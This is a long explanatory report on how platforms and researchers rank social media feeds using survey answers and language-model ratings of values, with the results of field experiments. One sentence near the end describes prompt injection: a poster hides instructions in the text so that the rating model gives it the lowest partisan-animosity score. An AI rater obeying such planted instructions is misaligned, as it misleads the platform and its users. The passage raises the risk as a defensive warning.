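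Pinterest, one of the institute's examples of a company that makes serious use of surveys, asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance". It uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems. Because the answers inform launch decisions rather than the ranking formula, the company doesn't need to predict how users would answer for every item.

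### YouTube's "valued watchtime"

YouTube has used surveys in ranking for longer than most platforms. Arab News reported early on that the company had begun using a very large, continuing survey to promote videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. YouTube's engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing.

YouTube explained in 2021 that, for its recommender, it asks people to rate a video from one to five stars and then asks why they chose that rating. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and the company checks its predictions against survey answers withheld from training. The ratings also help the company interpret behaviour. If someone shares every video they watch, even those they rate one or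 two stars, the software learns to give their shares little weight.

An item-level survey records the viewer's experience, which can be excellent even when the video is false. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it does not rely on satisfaction alone. Human raters assess the quality of information in some videos, models extend those judgments to the rest, and the recommender demotes "borderline" videos however much their viewers like them.

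The Mozilla Foundation disputes that satisfaction has displaced engagement at YouTube. It cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers, among other evidence, to argue that the platform still puts engagement before people's well-being. YouTube describes its signals but not their weights, so outsiders can't tell how often a predicted rating changes what ranks first. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta before helping to write up the workshop, told Hendrix that the dominant terms in ranking "are still engagement". None of the companies discussed here reports removing engagement terms.

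### Keeping rare answers from being drowned out

Adding a term to the formula is one way to use predicted answers. Kuaishou instead uses the answers to change the main ranking model. It asks people "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". If the company simply mixed the answers into its training data, billions of views and likes would overwhelm them.

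Li and colleagues therefore trained a small, separate network on the survey answers and attached it to the main model. Training the survey network doesn't change the main model's existing parameters, and the main model can use what the survey network has learned without overwriting it.

They then borrowed direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Here, each pair consists of a video that earned a better survey answer and one that earned a worse answer. The training minimises this penalty:

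penalty = −log σ(0.1 × (main model's margin − reference model's margin))

A model's margin is the logarithm of its score for the better video minus the logarithm of its score for the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the main model's margin grows relative to the reference model's. With language models, the reference is normally a frozen copy of the original model. Kuaishou instead uses its survey network, which keeps learning from new answers, because a frozen reference would soon be out of date.

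In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied survey answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about 0.5%, and the company's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

One part of the argument for the survey is circular. Li and colleagues treat behaviour as a noisy and biased sign of satisfaction, then validate their survey question by reporting that people who answer "satisfied" also watch and interact more than usual. This agreement suggests that the answers aren't random, but it can't show that they are better evidence of satisfaction than behaviour is.

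TikTok runs two surveys. One asks people whether they liked the videos they recently saw, and the other asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, what is wrong with it. According to Yu and colleagues, launching the survey model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. They acknowledge that some people may answer at random, which weighting cannot correct.

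### Two surveys at Meta

In January 2026, Meta described a model for Facebook Reels that it calls the User True Interest Survey. Every day the company picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who responded.

The survey first showed that only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had matched to someone's interests were a match according to that person. Meta's research suggested that people considered more than the topic, including a video's mood, sound and production style.

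Meta then trained a small extra layer on top of its main ranking model. The layer uses the main model's predictions and some new information about the user and the video to estimate the chance of a favourable answer. To make the task easier, the company reduced the five-point answers to two categories. Recall, the share of real matches that the model finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that are real, rose to 63.2%, so more than a third of the predicted matches are still wrong.

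Meta uses the prediction in its final ranking formula, which gives likely matches a modest boost and moves unlikely ones down. It also uses the prediction earlier, when the software searches for candidate videos. This earlier use may matter just as much, because the formula can only reorder videos that the search has found.

Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention and more high-quality niche videos, but its announcement gives no figures for either. It also omits the test's length and margins of error. The better ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because Meta designed the model to choose videos that would get them.

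Bakhshi and colleagues, who all worked for Meta, give much more detail about the second system. They wanted a question that would predict whether people come back, so they asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared it with two existing questions. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they collected answers in 18 countries on an unnamed social media platform:

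| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the person was to return for similar posts | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | How well the video matched the person's interests | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth the person's time | 76,263 |

The three measures partly overlap. When each person's answers were averaged by type of content, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. They were closer to "worth your time" for practical or motivational videos, and closer to interest for subjects such as celebrities and fashion.

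The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their basic model used each person's activity over the past 28 days, what they had done that day, how they had reacted to the video, and some background information. They added one survey answer at a time:

| Information in the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
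| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. People who expect to return are unsurprisingly more likely to do so, but five percentage points is a lot for one answer about one video. However, these figures come from people's real answers, while a live feed has to rely on predicted ones.

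For the live system, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to separate "likely" answers from "unlikely" ones, leaving out the neutral answers. The ranking formula uses the model's output through two thresholds rather than a single weight. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a "likely" answer is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. With a penalty rate of 0.5, a video at 0.18 would lose 0.10 and one at 0.37 would lose 0.005. A video between the two thresholds keeps its score, so uncertain predictions don't affect the ranking.

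They set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost. The target for demotions was only 60%, so viewers might have come back for about four in ten of the demoted videos.

The 14-day test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
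| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Sessions rose by three in every 10,000, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. The falls in complaints are much larger and clearer. At TikTok, reports and dislikes also fell by around 2%. So far, the best-supported benefit of survey models is that they help platforms avoid videos people object to. Complaints are also a more independent check than survey ratings, because they come from users' own actions and not from the surveys. Still, all these results come from the companies' own staff, who have more reason to publish a test that worked than one that failed.

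### What the questions leave out

Interest, satisfaction and the intention to return are different things, and none of them is well-being. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their survey and questionnaires about people's lasting interests or underlying values. They say they chose satisfaction because it captures the immediate experience of one video. The 2021 agenda had asked designers to give more weight to what people think after reflection, but viewers answer this survey by tapping a button while the video is still playing, which leaves them little time to reflect.

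Even overall satisfaction with a platform, a much narrower measure than well-being, is hard to influence. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to evaluate their products, and participants agreed that most ranking changes were too small to show up in the answers. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

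Companies have judged surveys largely by their connection to retention. Yu and colleagues support TikTok's satisfaction survey by noting that the share of "like" answers closely tracks the number of daily users. Meta emphasises that every use of its interest model improved its main retention measure. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question from the start to predict retention.

People who forecast their own behaviour in a survey will include behaviour they regret. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the host asks how likely the guest is to take another handful, a truthful guest will say "very likely". The question "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking for a considered judgment, but it did not improve predictions of who would return the next day. A company that chose between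 the two questions by how well they predicted retention would discard the one closer to the agenda's aims.

Stray reasonably defended retention to Hendrix, saying that people who come back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. A survey question that predicts return over years might therefore be a fair guide to value. But Bakhshi and colleagues measured return the next day and ran their live test for two weeks, and they say this does not establish longer-run value to users. We would also expect people with a habit to return the next day.

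Survey models fulfil one part of the agenda well. Stray and colleagues complained that nearly all the feedback recommenders receive is behavioural, and several large platforms now also train on survey answers. The published systems are much narrower than the agenda's larger aim of serving what people consider important in life. Their surveys cover viewers' own enjoyment or intentions, with TikTok's question about suitability as a partial exception, and leave out creators and people outside the platform.

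This narrowness comes more from the choice of questions than from the method. The same kind of model could learn to predict whether a person would say that a video taught them something, or would say a week later that they were glad they had watched it. The second question would need a delayed survey, which would probably get even fewer answers. A model trained on those answers would also have to pass a launch test. Facebook's model of which posts users would call "bad for the world" worked as intended, but people opened the app less often.

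## How can a language model rank a feed by stated values?

Large language models offer a quicker way to rank a feed by stated values because they can follow a written definition. Facebook's "bad for the world" model had to learn from users' answers, and values engineering usually needs a new set of labelled posts for every concern. With a language model, a designer describes a value in words, has the model rate how strongly each post expresses it, multiplies the ratings by weights, and reorders the feed.

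Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. A "societal objective function" is a ranking objective built from a concept that social scientists already know how to measure. Survey researchers have to define such concepts precisely so that different people apply them in the same way, and Jia and colleagues reasoned that the same precision would help a language model.

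### From a questionnaire to a prompt

Jia and colleagues chose a measure of "anti-democratic attitudes" that political scientists had recently used in a study of 32,059 people. Its eight parts include partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters. The original measure describes people, so they adapted it to posts by rating how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (no sign of it) to 3 (a strong presence). The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and posts with high totals go to the bottom of the feed.

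Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. For partisan animosity, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both. They then turned their rules into eight prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They refined the wording of the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200.

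The table shows how well the raters agreed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Attitude | The two researchers | GPT-4 and the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.80 | about 0 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.80 | 0.32 |
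| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Social distrust (of people in general) | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Social distance (avoiding the other side) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 did worst on the two attitudes most directly about democracy. Jia and colleagues explain that 99% of the test posts had a human rating of 1 for these, which made it hard to calibrate the model. For the same reason, the two attitudes contributed little to the totals.

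The totals depend heavily on tone, because the rules in the prompts mention emotion or exaggeration for all eight attitudes and name-calling for most. An insulting and emotional post that proposes nothing undemocratic scores at least 17 out of 24, while a calm post in favour of closing polling stations in the other party's areas would probably score no more than 11. The measure is therefore better at finding hostile posts than threats to democracy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and recommend balancing several values instead of ranking by one.

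### Testing the ranking on a fixed feed

Jia and colleagues built a mock social network to test whether this ranking changes how people feel. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed. Each feed had 60 real political posts. Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the ratings so that higher scores meant more animosity.

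| What people saw | Animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 points |
| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom of the feed reduced animosity by 0.25 SD compared with the engagement feed. But a chronological feed reduced it about as much, and showing no posts reduced it most. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against putting the most popular political posts first than for the new ranking. Jia and colleagues also conclude that engagement ranking may be the main risk, but they expect platforms to prefer a method that lets them keep curating the feed.

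The researchers made 21 comparisons between conditions, and the p-values in their table don't appear to include the correction for multiple comparisons that the paper describes. But a second experiment in June 2023, with 558 new people, found similar effects. Animosity fell by 0.25 SD when the feed was ranked by GPT-4's ratings, about as much as when it was ranked by the researchers' own (0.27 SD).

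In both experiments the effect came mainly from people with weak party ties. In the first, support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings, did not change. Hiding posts behind warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, while moving or replacing them did not. This may be partly because people could see the warnings but could not tell which posts the researchers had moved.

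The setting probably made the effect larger than it would be on a real platform. Every post was political, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that political content makes up about 2% of Facebook and 6% of Twitter. They also measured people's feelings right after they viewed the feed. Their engagement feed was simpler than a real one because it sorted posts by total reactions, comments and shares instead of predicting what each person would do.

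### Nineteen values at once

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues extended the method from one concept to Schwartz's 19 values and let users set the weights. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, each post's text, images and links, along with definitions of all 19 values and two posts they had rated by hand. The model rated the post on each value from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed). Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software calculated:

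score(post) = Σ weight of the value × the post's rating for that value

This is the second half of an ordinary ranking formula, with the ratings as quality scores. The researchers left out the predicted actions because all the posts came from X's "For You" feed, which had already selected them for engagement. Tied posts stayed in X's order.

The paper's appendix includes GPT-4o's ratings of some real posts. In one, an Amazon vice-president explains how managers fought to promote them. Another praises Tesla's new computing cluster. Suppose a user wants more achievement, less power and a little more humility:

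| Value | Weight | Promotion post | Tesla post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Power | −1 | −1 × 3 = −3 | −1 × 0 = 0 |
| Humility | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Score | | 4 | 5 |

The Tesla post ranks first, but the promotion post would have scored 6 and ranked first if GPT-4o had rated it 1 for power instead of 3. Many readers might also question whether a post about becoming a vice-president expresses any humility. Small differences in ratings can change the order, so it matters whose reading of a post the model reproduces.

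### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

In their first experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed side by side. One was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person held strongly, according to a questionnaire. Asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value, people chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 90% for caring, 62% for independent actions and 47% for respect.

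In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could change up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings, with a new set of posts each time. Those who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. Beyond that, changing more sliders made little difference. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and the planned test for a steady decline with each extra slider found no significant effect.

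Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, then people truly recognised their feed only about 45% of the time with one slider and 23% with several. Recognition also shows only that the sliders have a visible effect, not that people prefer the result.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then compared the value-based order with X's order for the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation was 0.06, which means that the two feeds put a given pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The result shows that the method changes the feed a great deal, but a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. The comparison also covers only the order of posts that X had already selected, and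 that selection might fit users' values better or worse than X's ordering does.

Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's ranking, according to GPT-4o's ratings, which were weighted towards the top of the feed. Ranking by people's own settings most increased the values concerned with other people and nature, such as caring and equality, by an average of 4.5 points per value, compared with 1.3 for achievement, power, wealth and reputation.

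### Alexandria in use

Kolluri and colleagues built a browser extension, Alexandria, that applies the method as people browse X. It first offers five varied values, which the user can turn up, turn down or ignore. It then suggests ten more that resemble the user's choices, and the user can open the full library of 78 at any time. Each time the user loads more posts, the extension collects about 70 and sends them to a server, where the smaller model GPT-4o-mini rates them on the chosen values. The extension then reorders the page.

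In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to the single value system they had tried first. Several liked seeing the feed change straight away. One noticed a lot of political content, worked out which settings might be causing it, and changed them. Some began to think about their feeds in terms of values. One woman, for example, saw "obedient" in the list, thought of videos about traditional wives, and decided the value wasn't for her.

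In the larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes and re-ranked their feeds about seven times on average. Those with the full library changed the weights of nearly half its values. Even the least popular value was used by 32% of them, which Kolluri and colleagues take as evidence that people need a large library. This is plausible, but the researchers were paying people to try the controls, and someone using the extension at home might change far fewer values. The starting screen may also have influenced their choices. The five values that everyone saw first included "knowledge, informativeness", which was the most used, and "collectivism", which was one of the two that people most often turned down.

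Kolluri and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings for 12 of the 78 values against those of five human raters, using 30 posts for each value. In 81% of cases, the model agreed with the raters' average about whether a value was present. Agreement ranged from 69% for "restraint" to 100% for "biological and physiological needs". They didn't check the other 66 values, so the accuracy of those ratings is unknown.

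### Ready-made scores for constructive comments

A platform that doesn't want to write its own definitions can use scores from another company. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offers Perspective, a service that websites can connect to their comment systems. It originally focused on detecting toxic comments. According to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024), Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" in April 2024. These identify qualities that might help people talk across their differences, including nuance, curiosity, personal stories, reasoning, and deference or appreciation.

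These attributes can change a ranking in ways a toxicity score can't. Suppose two comments are equally polite, but one dismisses an opponent's argument in a line while the other asks how the opponent reached it. A toxicity penalty would treat them alike, but a positive weight on curiosity would rank the second higher. Jia and colleagues' total has the same limit, because all posts that show none of the eight attitudes get the same best possible score.

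Attributes such as curiosity and personal storytelling describe how someone writes. A personal story can be misleading and a curious tone insincere, so a platform that used these attributes would still need another way to assess whether a comment is true.

### People see different values in the same post

All these systems give a post one rating per value, as if there were a correct answer. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers taught 1,079 Americans what Schwartz's values meant, then had each person rate 30 posts on those values. The 5,211 posts in the study came from real X feeds.

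People often disagreed about which values a post expressed and how strongly. Everyone who rated a post saying that not every disability is visible thought it strongly expressed equality, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But some saw it as a strong reminder to be humble when judging others, while others saw much less humility in it. One rater thought a post about an American football player thanking a former teacher was about gratitude, and another thought it was about the player's success.

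For each post, the researchers compared one person's ratings of the 19 values with other ratings of the same post:

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of everyone else's ratings | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| A personalised version of the trained model | 0.334 |

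Ordinary GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion from largely the same data. They found that GPT-4o's ratings were 0.95 points from the human average, while a typical person's were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. The two results can both be correct because most values are absent from most posts, so a model that gives low ratings everywhere will make small errors even if it can't tell which values stand out. Identifying those values matters more for ranking a feed than keeping the errors small.

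However, small disagreements lower the correlations in the table sharply. If two people each see only one value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlations to compare methods, not to judge how good any one method is.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in posts. Republicans were more likely than others to see certain values, such as pleasure and humility. An average rating would therefore misrepresent some groups' readings more than others'.

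Jia and colleagues' raters agreed far more, but they were two researchers applying rules they had written together. Their agreement shows that the rules are clear, though the public might still read the posts differently.

### Personalised scoring

Epstein and colleagues responded to the disagreement by predicting how each person would rate a post. They first trained GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts that people had largely agreed about. Separately, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and chose the 25 combinations of post and value that best revealed differences between raters. These became a questionnaire, with each question asking how far the post reflects the value. For each value, another model combined the trained GPT-4o's ratings with a person's 25 answers to predict that person's rating.

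The final correlation of 0.334 is about twice ordinary GPT-4o's 0.165. Most of the gain came from teaching the model what people agree on, which raised the correlation to 0.294, and the questionnaire added only 0.04. A platform could therefore get most of the benefit without asking users anything. The questionnaire helped men and Republicans somewhat more than others, which suggests that the shared ratings fit them less well.

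Personalised scoring works best when users choose values for their own feeds, since someone who turns up "caring" presumably means what they consider caring. It is harder to justify for a rule that applies to everyone. If a platform demotes posts for hostility, authors can reasonably expect a single standard, and a demotion based on a score that changes with the reader would be hard to explain or appeal.

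### A post can express a value without serving it

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' prompt includes a hand-rated post from a war zone about a child who died carrying a white flag, which they scored 6 out of 6 for caring and 5 for equality. The rating is reasonable because the post appeals to concern for others, but a user who turns up "caring" in the hope of a kinder feed could get many more posts like it.

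Jahanbakhsh and colleagues watched 13 people use the sliders while explaining their choices. One cared about protecting nature but turned that value down, expecting other users on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it". Another wanted posts about AI and turned up "achievement" to get them. These settings reflected people's predictions about content as well as their values, so a platform shouldn't treat slider settings as a direct statement of what someone believes.

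Jia and colleagues address part of this problem. They rated posts by the attitudes the posts would promote in readers, then measured two of those attitudes in an experiment. The experiment is essential because a rater who judges only a post's wording is guessing at its effect. The ranking reduced animosity but did not change support for undemocratic practices.

### Slant, manipulation and cost

A model's ratings may also reflect a particular cultural or political perspective. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that popular models tend to reflect Western values and left-leaning beliefs, and warn that their own ratings may overrepresent values that Western cultures prioritise. They add that this is hard to check without objectively correct labels. Jia and colleagues also warn that a model that poorly understands how a community speaks may fail to recognise anti-democratic posts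 from that community.

Without correct labels, a researcher could still partly check the scores by swapping the parties' names in a set of posts and seeing whether the scores change. Training on ratings from a wider range of people would also help, but Epstein and colleagues' raters were all American, so their data can't correct a bias towards American interpretations. Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o would probably follow the definitions more closely, but readers would still disagree, and someone would have to decide whose interpretation to use.

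Users may also try to manipulate the scores their posts receive. Jia and colleagues warn of "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions to the model inside the text it reads. For example, a user could instruct the model to give their post the lowest possible rating for partisan animosity.

Alexandria takes five to ten seconds to re-rank a page, but much of that time is spent waiting for X to send enough posts. A platform would already have the posts and could rate them before anyone opened the app. The ratings don't depend on users' weights, so the platform could rate each post once on every value and then apply each user's weights with simple arithmetic. The number of calls to the language model would depend on the number of posts, not the number of readers. Epstein and colleagues' personalised version keeps this advantage, because it adjusts the stored ratings with a much smaller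 model.

Cheaper models may be good enough for rating posts. GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, matched the researchers' order of posts about as well as GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.75. Jia and colleagues also suggest using a large model's ratings to train a small one that costs far less to run. The small model would be a trained classifier, as in values engineering, but a language model would do most of the labelling.

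## What happens when researchers re-rank live feeds?

Researchers have tested new rankings on people's own accounts because real feeds differ from mock social networks, where people read a page of political posts and then say how they feel. Real feeds mix politics with everything else, and people return to them for months. The first large experiments on real feeds found no effect on political attitudes, but some later ones have found small effects.

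### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and, in a second study, cut down on reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and another team removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these studies as finding that none of the changes affected polarization or other political attitudes.

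Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but did not change their attitudes.

These studies are good evidence that broad changes to a feed don't quickly change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about ranking by values, because none of the four changes selected posts by how they treat the other side. A chronological feed drops popular posts of every kind, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources loses civil posts along with hostile ones. To test the effect of hostile posts in particular, researchers had to move individual posts, which they found a way to do without a platform's help.

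### How a browser extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a desktop browser, the page asks X's servers for a batch of posts and displays the reply. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can change the batch on the way:

1. The extension intercepts the posts before they appear.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server.
3. The server scores the posts and puts them in a new order. It can also delete posts or add others.
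4. The extension passes the new list to the page, which displays it as usual.

The researchers need the user's consent but not the platform's. Re-ranking also delays the feed, and people might use a slow feed less whatever it contains. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the largest experiment of this kind, the server returned every batch after half a second, including the control group's unaltered batches, so a slower feed could not explain a difference between groups. The extension introduced the delay gradually over two weeks to discourage people from uninstalling it.

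The extension could reorder 50 posts at once on X, but Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so there it reordered the first 10 and then the next 35. It left advertisements and posts without text in place.

This kind of browser extension can't re-rank feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. It can reorder only the posts the platform has already selected, unless the researchers supply others from elsewhere. It also changes the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people, while the accounts they follow keep posting to suit the platform's usual algorithm.

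### A week of re-ranking on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used an extension to test whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025. The extension flagged a political post if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had taught a language model to detect. Before re-ranking began, flagged posts made up 10.6% of what people saw.

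In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study. The researchers chose people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X every day, only in a browser. They ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved flagged posts so far down the feed that people would have to scroll a lot to reach them. In the other, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the person's own politics.

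Descriptions of the study mention both ten days and one week because it had two phases. For the first three days, the extension left the feeds unchanged so that researchers could record how people normally felt and behaved. It then re-ranked the feeds for seven days, and participants answered the final survey the day after the study ended. Stray and colleagues refer to "ten days of treatment", which includes the three days before re-ranking began.

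| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen, compared with the control group | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% margin for the final survey | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |
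| Sadness, questions in the feed | −3.68 points | +4.38 points |

All the scales run from 0 to 100. The margins in the final survey come close to zero, so either result alone would be unconvincing, but together they are more convincing because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effect was also similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

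The changes in anger and sadness were significant only in the questions people answered while scrolling, not in the final survey. Neither experiment significantly changed how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked, reposted and wrote.

One experiment removed nine in ten flagged posts and the other added about a quarter more, but their effects were similar in size. The inserted posts may have been unusually striking, or the margins of error may have been too wide to detect a real difference. A platform therefore can't use the study to estimate the effect of, for example, halving the number of hostile posts.

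In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attitudes predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and biased evaluation of political facts. Support for undemocratic practices did not predict them. These results fit the measure, which mostly detects a hostile tone.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether other rankings would also reduce polarization, and whether the effect would last. Jonathan Stray, who led the 2022 synthesis of values for recommenders, ran it with more than 40 co-authors and published the results in March 2026.

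The team invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms. Judges from related academic fields, including Guess from the Meta studies, assessed the entries for scientific interest and whether the team could run them. Three entries won a place. The team added two simpler rankers of its own, which used the bridging attributes from Jigsaw's Perspective service. Jigsaw helped pay for those two.

- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that scored well on six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
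- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also lowered posts that contained insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 outlets that two ratings organisations consider reliable. These made up at most 15% of what a person saw in a day, and the software matched them to subjects already in the person's feed.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against party stereotypes. One of its model examples was a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
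- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find worthwhile.

The first two rankers only reordered the posts the platform had sent, moving each by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50. The other three also brought in posts from outside, so their effects reflect both the choice of posts and the choice of sources. The team had planned to include "nuance" among the bridging qualities but dropped it after finding that the classifier mostly measured the length of a comment.

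Recruitment cost more than $400,000. More than 250,000 people began a screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The software randomly assigned each participant to one ranker or to the platforms' normal ranking, and used that assignment on Facebook, X and Reddit at once.

The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but its last survey took place in mid-January, after three to four months of re-ranking. The two bridging rankers started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. The published effects combine the January survey with one from the week before the November election, when those three rankers had been running on Facebook for about one or two weeks.

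### What the five rankers changed

Across all five rankers, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A change of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party.

In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. Time is in minutes per day, and a negative figure for reported experience means a worse experience.

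| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
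| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

All five rankers reduced the index, two of them by a statistically significant amount. The team warns that it had too few participants to tell the rankers apart, so their order in the table could easily be due to chance. That order doesn't show that adding news works better than choosing posts both parties would like, or that demoting toxic posts adds anything to promoting constructive ones.

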